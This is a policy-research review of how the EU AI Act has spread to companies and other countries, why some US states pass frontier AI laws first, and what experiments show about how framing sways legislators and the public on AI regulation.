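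The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) describes how the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring. High-risk uses, including hiring, education, health care and policing, remain legal, but developers must manage the risks, document how the system works, allow for human oversight and monitor it after release. Developers of limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and minimal-risk systems face no new duties. General-purpose models have separate rules, and CSIS explains that their developers must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If training a model took at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, its developer also has the four duties on evaluation, risk, incidents and security. The most serious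 breaches of the Act can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Which duties apply so far?

The AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models that August, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Most of the high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a week before that date.

It did so through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June, and it came into force on 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit checks, now have until 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

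The European Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards and other support tools were late. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, it has to work out for itself what a duty such as "human oversight" requires. The Commission originally wanted the high-risk duties to start once it had confirmed that the standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates instead, as the leasing trade group Leaseurope notes. Data Protection Report found that most member states were also not on track to set up their enforcement authorities by the August 2026 deadline.

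The Omnibus weakened parts of the AI Act, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also added new banned uses and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

The AI Act's rules for a few model developers took effect on time, but those for companies throughout the economy did not, as with California's and Colorado's laws.

The delay also affects how far the Act can spread. Many companies can now put off paying to comply in Europe and deciding whether to apply the high-risk rules elsewhere. Legislators outside Europe will have no results from those rules to study until 2028 at the earliest. If they copied the rules anyway, they would need their own standards or have to wait for Europe's.

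### Testing the predictions from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung used the Commission's April 2021 draft to predict how far each part of the Act would spread. The table lists their predictions about companies next to the current state of each duty.

| Part of the Act | Predicted de facto spread | Does the duty apply yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Since February 2025 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Likely | From August 2028 |
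| AI for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | From December 2027 |
| AI for credit decisions | Unlikely, because lenders mostly serve one region | From December 2027 |
| Notices about chatbots and AI-generated content | Weak | Since August 2026, with a few months' grace for some older systems |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Since August 2025 |

Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident in their prediction about high-risk AI in products. The duties for such AI won't apply until 2028, so nobody can check the prediction yet, and it could still prove right.

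They expected the bans to have little effect outside Europe because a company can respond by withdrawing the product from Europe, which changes nothing for customers elsewhere. But they thought a ban might make a practice look less acceptable abroad.

The notices are harder to attribute to the EU because China, another large market, acted first. China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation, almost a year before the EU's duty began. It requires both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A company that now labels such content everywhere may be following Chinese law as much as European law.

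The 2021 draft of the AI Act had no duties for developers of general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that these developers would adapt their models anyway, so that customers could use them to build high-risk products that met EU rules. The final Act regulates the developers directly, so a company that complies may simply be doing what the law requires.

We also can't treat a safety framework as a sign of EU influence, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published one in 2023. Risks that only Europe covers would be more informative. CSIS notes that the EU's Code of Practice includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the US state laws on frontier AI leave out. The code would have spread de facto if a developer added a safeguard against manipulation because of it and kept that safeguard on for American users.

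Companies can also respond by changing a product only in Europe. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* argues that some US firms did this under earlier EU digital laws, either redesigning only their European services or making separate versions for Europe. The article names no products, but Siegmann and Anderljung had expected something similar from the EU's 2022 laws on online platforms, because a platform can often run different settings in different countries quite cheaply.

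### Who cites the Act?

The most widely quoted evidence of de facto spread comes from a dataset the Thomson Reuters Foundation compiled with UNESCO on how 2,972 companies govern their use of AI. The companies range from banks to mining companies, and most use AI rather than develop it.

Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports the foundation's main finding that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation called the effect limited so far but "visible, significant, and concentrated where market incentives to align are strongest".

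Only 13% of the companies in the dataset, or about 386, claimed to follow any AI governance framework. Of those, 53%, or about 205, cited the Act. The 47% of these that are outside the EU therefore come to roughly 96 companies, or about 3% of the dataset.

The dataset has 676 companies from Europe, not counting Britain, and 2,296 from everywhere else. Companies outside the EU make up over three-quarters of the dataset but less than half of those citing the Act. About 16% of the European companies cited it, compared with 4% of the others. The gap between EU and non-EU companies is slightly wider, because the foundation counts Swiss and Norwegian companies as European.

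Even so, companies cited the Act far more often than any other framework. Among companies that named a framework, 12% cited the risk-management framework from the US standards institute NIST, and 10% cited international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. About 34 companies in the non-EU group (35%) were American, and more than half of those were in information technology. One in five of the American IT companies in the dataset cited the Act, so its influence seems strongest among companies likely to sell AI in Europe.

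The foundation chose more companies from industries where it thought AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights, and picked the largest in each by stock-market value and number of employees. It aimed for about 60% from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones, and replaced some lower-ranked companies with ones investors had nominated. Large companies are more likely to do business in Europe, so citations are probably rarer among companies in general.

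A language model then read each company's public documents and filled in a questionnaire, recording an answer only where the documents gave clear evidence. Analysts checked at least 10% of the results, and companies could correct their own entries. A company that followed the Act but never mentioned it in public would look the same as one that ignored it, unless it answered the survey.

Overstating the Brussels effect is the more serious risk of measuring it by citations, because a company can mention a law without obeying it. The Thomson Reuters Foundation found that under 3% of companies publicly reported having a formal register of their AI models. Hajdari adds that even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Most of these companies aren't breaking the law, since the high-risk duties haven't started, but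 a citation doesn't show that a company is already doing what the Act will require.

The European Commission confirms that the Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. Hajdari first writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later writes that it can bind companies outside the EU. An American software company that cites the Act may therefore just be acknowledging a law that applies to its European sales. Others may have joined the AI Pact, in which the Commission invites companies from Europe and beyond to comply early.

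A clearer case of de facto spread would be a bank in Toronto that tested its hiring software to EU standards before using it on Canadian applicants. We can't learn how often that happens from where companies have their headquarters.

### What other countries took from it

Fewer governments than companies have taken up the Act. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, compared other countries' approaches with the Act about a year after its adoption. She found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and that Peru had two laws that followed the EU's model. The table draws mainly on her account.

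| Country | What it took from the Act | What it left out or weakened | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The language of risk and transparency, with extra duties for "high-impact" systems | Bans, and heavy checks before launch | A law passed in December 2024 and in force since 2026, with fines of up to about €21,000 |
| Brazil | Levels of risk: excessive, high and lower | Some high-risk duties, after industry objected | A bill that the Senate approved in late 2024 and sent to the lower house |
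| Peru | Much of the general design | Strong oversight, according to analysts | Two laws, but doubts about enforcement |
| Japan | Little | Binding duties | Voluntary frameworks |
| Switzerland | Compatibility with EU rules, to protect its exporters | The Act itself | Targeted changes to existing laws |
| Norway | The Act as a whole | Nothing major | Being written into national law |

Norway's case is weak evidence that other countries find the Act persuasive, because Norway belongs to the EU's single market and normally has to adopt its rules. Switzerland also trades heavily with the EU but is free to reject the Act, and has chosen not to adopt it. It plans instead to apply a Council of Europe treaty on AI through its existing laws.

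South Korea is the closest example of a country that voluntarily followed the EU and has a working law, but it borrowed much more of the EU's vocabulary than of its enforcement. Developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with a ministry, and outside certification is optional. Officials mostly act once a system is on the market, when they can demand changes or impose a fine. The maximum fine is less than a thousandth of the EU's €35 million. The government also offers tax breaks and research funding to help Korean AI companies grow. South Korea's law took effect well before the EU's own high-risk duties because the Omnibus delayed them.

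Canada's bill had much in common with the EU's approach, but years of parliamentary debate hadn't turned it into law when Bologa wrote.

Other observers would give a different list. Greenleaf counts Chile's legislature as imitating the Act, while Bologa doesn't mention Chile. As with the GDPR, the number of copies depends on how closely a law must resemble the original to count as one.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to borrow from the EU, because China had often modeled its laws on European ones. But they also noted that China had begun writing its own AI rules. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the EU had finished the Act, so China can't have copied them from the final text. The prediction about the United States looks sounder so far, since Congress hasn't passed anything resembling the Act.

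Some governments used a model other than the EU's AI Act. Nigeria's national AI strategy, published in September 2025, drew explicitly on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's report. UNESCO helped to produce that report and has an interest in showing its own influence, but a strategy that names its source is still better evidence of borrowing than one that merely resembles another text. A voluntary recommendation is also easier to adopt than a law because it doesn't require a regulator.

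### Why has the Act attracted fewer imitators than the GDPR?

Bologa collects several explanations. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo argues that the Act is too complicated to copy because it combines product-safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law. Marco Almada and Anca Radu point out that the EU acted before international bodies had agreed on an approach. The Act also makes companies pay for much of their compliance before they can sell anything. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the Commission estimated the draft's high-risk rules would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a system. A study for the Commission put the figure as high as 17%.

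Governments also get less in return for copying the AI Act than for copying the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung expected no reward like the GDPR's easier data transfers, because the draft AI Act didn't offer countries with equivalent laws easier access.

Even copying the GDPR did not reliably earn countries the EU's approval for free data transfers. ITIF notes that India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa all adopted similar rules but had not received approval by January 2026. Argentina and Uruguay were the only countries in the Global South that had it. This may make some governments reluctant to copy another demanding European law.

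Bologa thinks other legislatures could still copy the Act after a scandal, because they would be in a hurry and would have a complete text to work from, as American states had with California's breach-notification law after the ChoicePoint data breach. But California's law was already in force, whereas the EU's rules for AI hiring software would still be on hold if a scandal over such software broke before December 2027.

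### Did Europe lead, or did everyone learn together?

Bologa looked at laws and the Thomson Reuters Foundation looked at company documents, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether the Act has spread. Large technology firms could easily refer to the Act often even if few legislators follow it. The foundation has a stake in its conclusion, because it runs the disclosure project that produced the data and argues that the results support mandatory reporting.

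Technology companies save money if fewer countries adopt strict rules, so their objections to the Act, and those of any group they fund, deserve the same caution. But opponents don't always play down the Act's influence. ITIF, which wants countries in the Global South to reject EU-style AI rules, describes the Act as increasingly a global reference point. A warning about European influence is more compelling if that influence is large, so ITIF and EU officials both have reason to say it is.

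In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Ben Crum doubts that the EU will set the global rule and expects governments to learn from one another instead. In his account, nobody yet knows which rules for AI work, so each government tries its own approach, watches the others and copies whatever seems useful. The EU copies from others too. He points out that the Act itself leaves a lot undecided, which makes it better suited to gradual revision than to adoption abroad. His 2025 assessment was of the Act's likely influence; he did not measure its effects.

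Crum also argues that the AI market may be less concentrated than search or social media, in which case a few companies couldn't spread EU rules worldwide. This argument is more persuasive for hiring tools and medical software than for frontier models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. His theory also depends on governments having results to learn from, and the Omnibus has delayed the most important ones.

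CSIS makes a similar argument about frontier models in particular, saying that the EU and US rules coevolved. CSIS accepts that EU policy may have had some influence, but the EU also drew on US policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order appeared while the EU was still negotiating its rules for general-purpose models, and the negotiators used the order's computing threshold as a benchmark.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported California's SB 1047. Shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, Bengio began chairing the group that worked on risk mitigation for the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the code's transparency group and co-wrote the expert report behind SB 53. The same philanthropists funded some of the advocacy groups involved on both sides of the Atlantic. California's expert report and the final EU code came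 out within about a month of each other in 2025.

Shared advisers gave ideas a way to travel between Europe and California, but that doesn't establish which ideas did. Bommasani could as easily have taken Californian ideas to Europe as brought European ones to California. The texts of the laws are better evidence. New York copied whole definitions from California's SB 53, whereas the American laws lack some of the EU Act's most distinctive features. The EU's lower computing threshold covers about 18 models, compared with three under the American threshold, according to an Epoch AI count cited by CSIS. Illinois requires outside audits, while the EU Act leaves outside evaluation optional. California had also already worked on its own bill, SB 1047, so it would probably have passed a frontier law even if the EU had not.

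This explanation works much less well outside Europe and the United States. CSIS notes that the Global South was not represented in the process. Nobody from Peru helped write the Act, for example, although Peruvian legislators could borrow from it.

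## Which institutional features make a jurisdiction adopt early?

California, New York and Illinois, the three states with full frontier AI laws, are all large, fairly rich and Democratic. Any of those traits might explain why they acted first, but three cases are too few to separate their effects. Researchers have mostly studied AI bills of every kind instead, which gives them hundreds of cases but doesn't directly show why some states adopt frontier AI laws early.

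### Which states introduce the most AI bills?

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) compared all 50 states for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*. They collected 385 AI bills, which they date from January 2023 to October 2025. For each state, they recorded the population's age, income per person, success in lifting people out of poverty, the governor's party and its voters' political leaning.

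They used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which looks for combinations of traits that occur with an outcome and allows several combinations to lead to the same outcome. A regression usually estimates how much each trait matters on average when the others stay the same. In QCA, the researcher scores every state from 0 to 1 on each trait, so a very rich state might get 0.9 for high income. A state's score on a combination is its lowest score on any trait in it. A rich state with a Republican governor therefore scores close to zero on "rich, with a Democratic governor".

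Two measures describe how well a combination of traits fits an outcome. *Consistency* is the share of states with the combination that also have the outcome, and *coverage* is the share of states with the outcome that have the combination. Suppose four of ten states are rich and have a Democratic governor. Three of those four introduce many AI bills, and so do three of the other six. Consistency is 3/4, or 75%, and coverage is 3/6, or 50%. Denford and colleagues discuss only coverage, which makes it hard to tell how often a state had the right traits and still did little.

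The table shows the combinations they found for AI bills as a whole.

| Activity | Combination | States they name |
|---|---|---|
| High | Democratic-leaning voters and a younger population | California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York, Washington, Nevada, Virginia |
| High | High income and a Democratic governor | The first six above, plus Massachusetts and Connecticut |
| Low | Republican-leaning voters | Most conservative states, including Montana and South Carolina |
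| Low | An older population and lower income | Hawaii, Maine, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and others |
| Low | An older population and a Republican governor | Florida, Vermont, West Virginia and others |

Denford and colleagues conclude that two barriers, one material and one ideological, hold states back. Some states lack money and expertise, even if their legislators recognise the risks, and they need investment and institutional support. Others could afford to act but distrust regulation, and they need a bill with a different framing or a broader coalition.

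Limited resources should be less of a barrier once another state has done the drafting. A much poorer state than Illinois could copy California's text at little cost, but it would still have to pay people to enforce it.

The study has some weaknesses. It puts Virginia among states with a Republican governor when it discusses transparency bills, but among states with a Democratic governor when it discusses governance bills. The data end in October 2025, when Virginia's governor was still a Republican. Denford and colleagues also don't mention adjusting for the total number of bills each legislature introduces, so some of the high activity may come from legislatures that introduce many bills on every subject.

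### Introducing a bill is not passing it

By late June 2025, New York had introduced the most AI measures that year, but Texas had passed the most, according to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025). The Texas legislature and governor were Republican.

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), by the same research team, reports that about 39% of bills on responsible governance had become law, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and trust. Bills protecting individuals passed least often. One combination linked to bills not passing was high income with Democratic-leaning voters, so some of the states that introduce the most bills also have many that don't pass. The team speculates that powerful tech companies in those states persuade legislators to slow bills down.

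The study's cut-off date, 20 October 2025, also matters because bills still pending then counted as not passed. New York and Illinois hadn't yet enacted their frontier laws, so only California's counted as passed.

### What an earlier study found

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) studied an earlier set of 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. It used event history analysis, as Berry and Berry did for lotteries.

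States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suspect that legislators didn't want voters to think they were promoting a technology that destroys jobs. The unemployment result is more informative than the inflation result, because unemployment varied between states. For inflation, they used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, and their data begin in 2017, so they had only six inflation figures.

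Party control explained little. States where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers were more likely to adopt, but this result was only weakly significant (p < 0.10) and disappeared in the analysis of which states introduced bills. Neither the governor's party nor the legislature's average ideology had a significant effect on adoption.

Party mattered more when individual legislators voted. Parinandi and colleagues examined 32 final votes and separated consumer-protection bills from the rest, most of which promoted economic development. On consumer-protection bills, their model put the chance of a yes vote at 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. Even the Republican figure is high because legislative leaders seldom hold a final vote on a bill they expect to lose. Liberal legislators were also more likely than conservative ones to vote for these bills. Votes on the other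 bills showed no clear party divide.

The two teams disagree less than their main findings suggest. Denford and colleagues' January study covered introduced bills, while Parinandi and colleagues' main results covered enacted ones. When Parinandi and colleagues looked at introductions, they also found fewer AI bills in states that had voted for Donald Trump.

They also covered different periods. The earlier data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and include many bills that set up study groups or encouraged investment, which legislators of either party could support. In *Making AI policy* (2025), a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Parinandi called the study "already dated". He had found no sign that states followed their neighbours or states with similar politics, but he expected more copying in the years ahead. Four months later, New York's governor agreed to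 adopt much of California's text.

The two methods could produce different results even with identical data. If a Democratic governor made a difference only in rich states, a regression that estimated one average effect for all 50 could miss it, while QCA might find it. But QCA can also find accidental patterns. Five traits, each either high or low, can combine in 32 ways, which leaves fewer than two states per combination on average. Richer states also tend to vote Democratic, and neither method can fully separate traits that nearly always occur together.

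### Do better-resourced legislatures act first?

Income is only a rough measure of whether a state can write a technical law. Political scientists use a more direct measure called *legislative professionalism*, which is how closely a state legislature resembles Congress in pay, staff and time in session. The usual version, the Squire Index, divides each of the three by the figure for the US House of Representatives and averages the results. A legislature with 30% of the House's pay, 20% of its staff and 40% of its session length would score 0.30.

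Legislatures with more staff and time should find it easier to question experts and draft detailed rules. *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) compared an index of legislative professionalism with the number of AI bills in 43 states in 2023 and 2024. California, New York and Massachusetts ranked near the top on professionalism and had many AI bills. North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho had one bill each.

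The pattern had large exceptions. Virginia ranked 33rd on professionalism but fifth on AI bills, Texas ranked 24th but seventh, and New Jersey ranked sixth but only 13th. Party could account for much of the pattern, because Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures and Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional. Parinandi and colleagues included professionalism and party in the same model and found no significant link between professionalism and introducing AI bills.

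A single index may also hide which resource matters. Bowen and Greene argue that researchers lose information when they combine pay, staff and session length into one score. For example, a legislature might have expert staff but too little time to use them.

Utah has one of the least professional state legislatures, but lack of staff was probably not the main obstacle to its frontier AI bill, which failed after the White House opposed it. States can also bring in outside expertise. *Regulating AI* (2026) counted 31 states that had set up committees to study AI. Convening experts helped California write SB 53, but most states with study committees haven't passed a frontier AI law.

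### How governors change what passes

Both studies recorded the governor's party, but governors from the same party can treat AI bills very differently. Newsom, Polis, Hochul and Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, are all Democrats who blocked or weakened AI bills from Democratic legislators.

KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills* reports that overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers and rarely happens, and that Newsom vetoed 18% of the bills that reached him in 2024. Colorado's Polis vetoed 12 bills in 2026, the most in any of his eight years in office, although his fellow Democrats led the legislature (Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026)).

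Counting vetoes understates a governor's influence, because a veto threat can stop a bill without appearing in the official record. According to LexBlog, Connecticut's House didn't take up the Senate's 2024 and 2025 AI bills after Governor Lamont threatened a veto. He worried that regulation would drive businesses out of the state.

In 2026, Lamont made a deal with the bill's author, James Maroney, who co-chairs the committee responsible for it. The new version included two things Lamont wanted, a state-supervised program for testing AI products and protections for children on social media. Freshfields' *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17. Connecticut was no richer or more Democratic than it had been a year earlier. According to WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations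 on chatbots, social media* (2026), Lamont said he had changed his mind because the federal government had done so little.

New York's governor can also sign a bill after its sponsors promise to amend it, with changes called chapter amendments. Hochul did this with the RAISE Act, and had earlier used chapter amendments to narrow a law on the state government's own use of AI, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a replacement took another year. New York's practice may therefore help a bill survive a governor's objections, though in a weaker form.

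### Calendars and committees

A state can also adopt late because its legislature isn't in session. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota as holding regular sessions only every other year. All four met in 2025, so they couldn't have copied SB 53 in 2026 without a special session.

Most state legislatures meet every year, but many finish by summer. New York and California enacted protections for children using chatbots in the autumn of 2026. According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, other states were expected to consider such protections only after legislatures reconvened the following year. A gap of several months between one state's law and the next may therefore be due more to legislative calendars than to hesitation.

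Short legislative sessions make delay a more effective way to block a bill. Connecticut's House passed its AI bill on 1 May 2026, five days before the session had to end, so another week of disagreement could have set supporters back a year. Complicated bills can still pass in a short session. Pluribus News reports that Virginia's bill on high-risk AI passed in only 60 days, though Governor Youngkin then vetoed it.

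Committee chairs and chamber leaders decide which bills get a vote. Parinandi and colleagues found that members of the committee handling a consumer-protection bill were more likely to vote for it. Those members may have shaped the bill to their liking, or legislators who care about the subject may seek seats on that committee. Final votes can't show how many bills a hostile chair stopped earlier.

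### Do the frontier laws fit the pattern?

Very few bills in any of these datasets are about frontier safety. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) found that the largest group, 223 bills, concerned the public sector. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports only a handful of AI safety bills each session, among thousands on AI. A state might therefore have many AI bills and no interest in catastrophic risk.

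The three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, are among the six that had both combinations Brookings linked to high activity. If three of the 50 states had acted at random, the chance of all three coming from those six would be about one in a thousand. That figure overstates the evidence, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's law and so didn't act independently.

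The other three, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington, have no frontier law. In QCA terms, having both combinations has 100% coverage for frontier laws but only 50% consistency. Massachusetts is also wealthy and Democratic, and has one of the most professional legislatures, but it has no frontier law either. Its legislators introduced a frontier bill modelled on SB 53 within weeks of Newsom signing SB 53, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025). A year later, the Massachusetts bill had not become law.

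Connecticut is a partial case. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Legislation* (2026) explains that the state's new law protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and requires the largest ones to set up anonymous internal reporting. The law uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. But the maximum penalty for these provisions is $1,000 per violation, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53, and they don't require a published safety framework.

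The three states that adopted frontier laws are also the most populous of the six, so population separates adopters from non-adopters more neatly than wealth or party does. Parinandi and colleagues found some evidence, again at the loose p < 0.10 level, that states with larger economies were more likely to adopt AI laws. This may be because developers can't easily abandon a large market. But a trait unrelated to adoption would still have a one in twenty chance of ranking the three adopters highest, and with many traits to test, some may do so by chance.

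The profile is much worse at predicting which states introduce frontier bills. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists six states with such bills that year: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The last three are firmly Republican, and a Republican introduced Michigan's bill in 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). In this small sample, the ideological barrier seems to stop frontier bills from passing but not from being introduced.

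Maryland, New Jersey and Washington may also be slower than the others. AEI listed the adopters in October 2026, when SB 53 was barely a year old, and that is too early to tell late adopters from states that will never adopt.

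## Do framings change what legislators and the public support?

Denford and colleagues suggested that states whose legislators distrust regulation may need a bill framed differently. Their advice assumes that framing changes what legislators will support, but the largest experiment on state legislators and AI tested only whether a message got their attention.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

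For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar that December.

Each email told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, just described the think tank. Each of these types came in two framings, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

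Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, although they put the figure for stories at 30% in a later blog post. The ethical and competitive framings did equally well with both parties.

Those percentages are relative increases. If 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged (an invented figure), a story would have raised that to about 134. The control emails also had a framing, so the experiment had no unframed comparison. It shows that ethics drew as much attention as competition, but not that framing has no effect.

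Engagement is also weak evidence of how a legislator would vote. A legislator might click on the China story because they want safety rules or because they fear such rules would help China, and the person clicking may have been an assistant.

A story can attract attention and still reduce support. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe et al., 2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. Stories about AI might work differently, since childcare is a more familiar subject than AI was in 2021, but we can't tell from click counts whether they do.

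Other researchers have come closer to measuring votes. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) tested whether giving randomly chosen state legislators research on pending proposals affected their support. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare the positions of those who had heard about a bill with those who hadn't. The same design would work for framing with two versions of each briefing.

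The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT was released. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states that had not yet passed any AI law. State legislators have seen many more AI bills since then, so an introductory email might interest fewer of them now. The results were equal for both parties, but that may no longer hold, since *How New Issues Become Polarized* describes bipartisan opportunities on AI narrowing after the early years. Neither framing was about catastrophe, which is the main risk the frontier laws address.

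### What people choose when they have to choose

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report more recent evidence from a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random.

Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

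- whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation;
- whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules;
- whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. They also preferred government to firms and international to national rules, but by only about 3 points each.

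The 12-point average includes the about 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. This implies that when people had to choose between safety and innovation, roughly 61% chose safety. People also chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the order evenly, so this habit doesn't distort their results, but it suggests that many people held their preferences loosely.

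The preference for safety was the most consistent across countries.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or firms? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Britain | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |
| India | Safety, but weakly | No significant preference | International |
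| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |

The result for India is uncertain. Lundgren and Tallberg describe it as a modest preference for safety in their main text but report in the supplement that it fell just short of statistical significance.

The preference for government looks fragile too. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first, whichever subject came first. Since the preference averaged only about 3 points, people seem to have had almost none at first.

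Lundgren and Tallberg preregistered eight hypotheses. The three about overall preferences held for the whole sample, though not in every country. Four others also held. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to harm them personally, cared more about safety. People who favoured international cooperation preferred international rules.

The eighth hypothesis, that left-leaning people would prefer government rules more strongly than right-leaning people, largely failed because the difference was modest. Party loyalty could still matter, because the survey measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used voting intentions instead. In its 2023 data on 1,506 people in Germany, support for legal requirements on AI depended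 on political alignment.

Lundgren and Tallberg designed their experiment to compare kinds of regulation, but it also offers some evidence about framing. The imaginary proposals had no details beyond the three features, so "safety" and "innovation" were little more than labels. A real bill comes with duties and costs, which a voter who likes the label may dislike. The 12 points are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the effect of calling a bill a safety bill.

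### Jobs and the race with China

Warnings about job losses may increase support for regulating AI, but perhaps only among some people. Heinrich and Witko (2024) found that framing AI automation as a threat to jobs raised support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). A population-wide average could hide such an effect, or make it look as if everyone had responded a little.

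The most prominent framing among opponents of regulation is national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines how AI companies answered the federal government's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted the plan to "strengthen American national security", and Google described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. The paper argues that such language turns a choice among many reasonable policies into a yes-or-no question about national survival, making it nearly impossible to argue for meaningful regulation.

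The companies' letters show that they expected this argument to work, but not whether it did, because nobody knows what officials would have done without it. "Nearly impossible" is also too strong for the states, since California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws after the companies made their case. Security can also be a reason to regulate. Someone worried about China might well support the part of SB 53 on protecting model weights.

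### Does Congress follow the public's framing?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used tweets from 2017 to 2019 to study where legislators get their framings in ordinary politics. An experiment that tests messages written by researchers can't show this. Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and used keyword lists to sort them into three framings: innovation (mainly economic growth), ethics, and competition with other countries.

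The main analysis tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The table shows how congressional tweets changed when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, enough to make a fairly busy week.

| Framing | Average weekly tweets from Congress | Increase in a busy week | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets about AI | 6.66 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 20% | 0.015 |
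| Ethics | 1.98 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 4% | 0.733 |

Congress seemed to follow the public on AI in general and on innovation, but there was no significant link for ethics or competition. Schiff had expected the public to have a special influence on ethics, since ordinary people bear many of AI's harms.

The lack of a clear link for ethics is weak evidence that none exists, because members of Congress posted only about two tweets about ethics a week. The estimated 13% increase could be real but too small to detect with so little data. The competition result is based on even less data, under one tweet a week.

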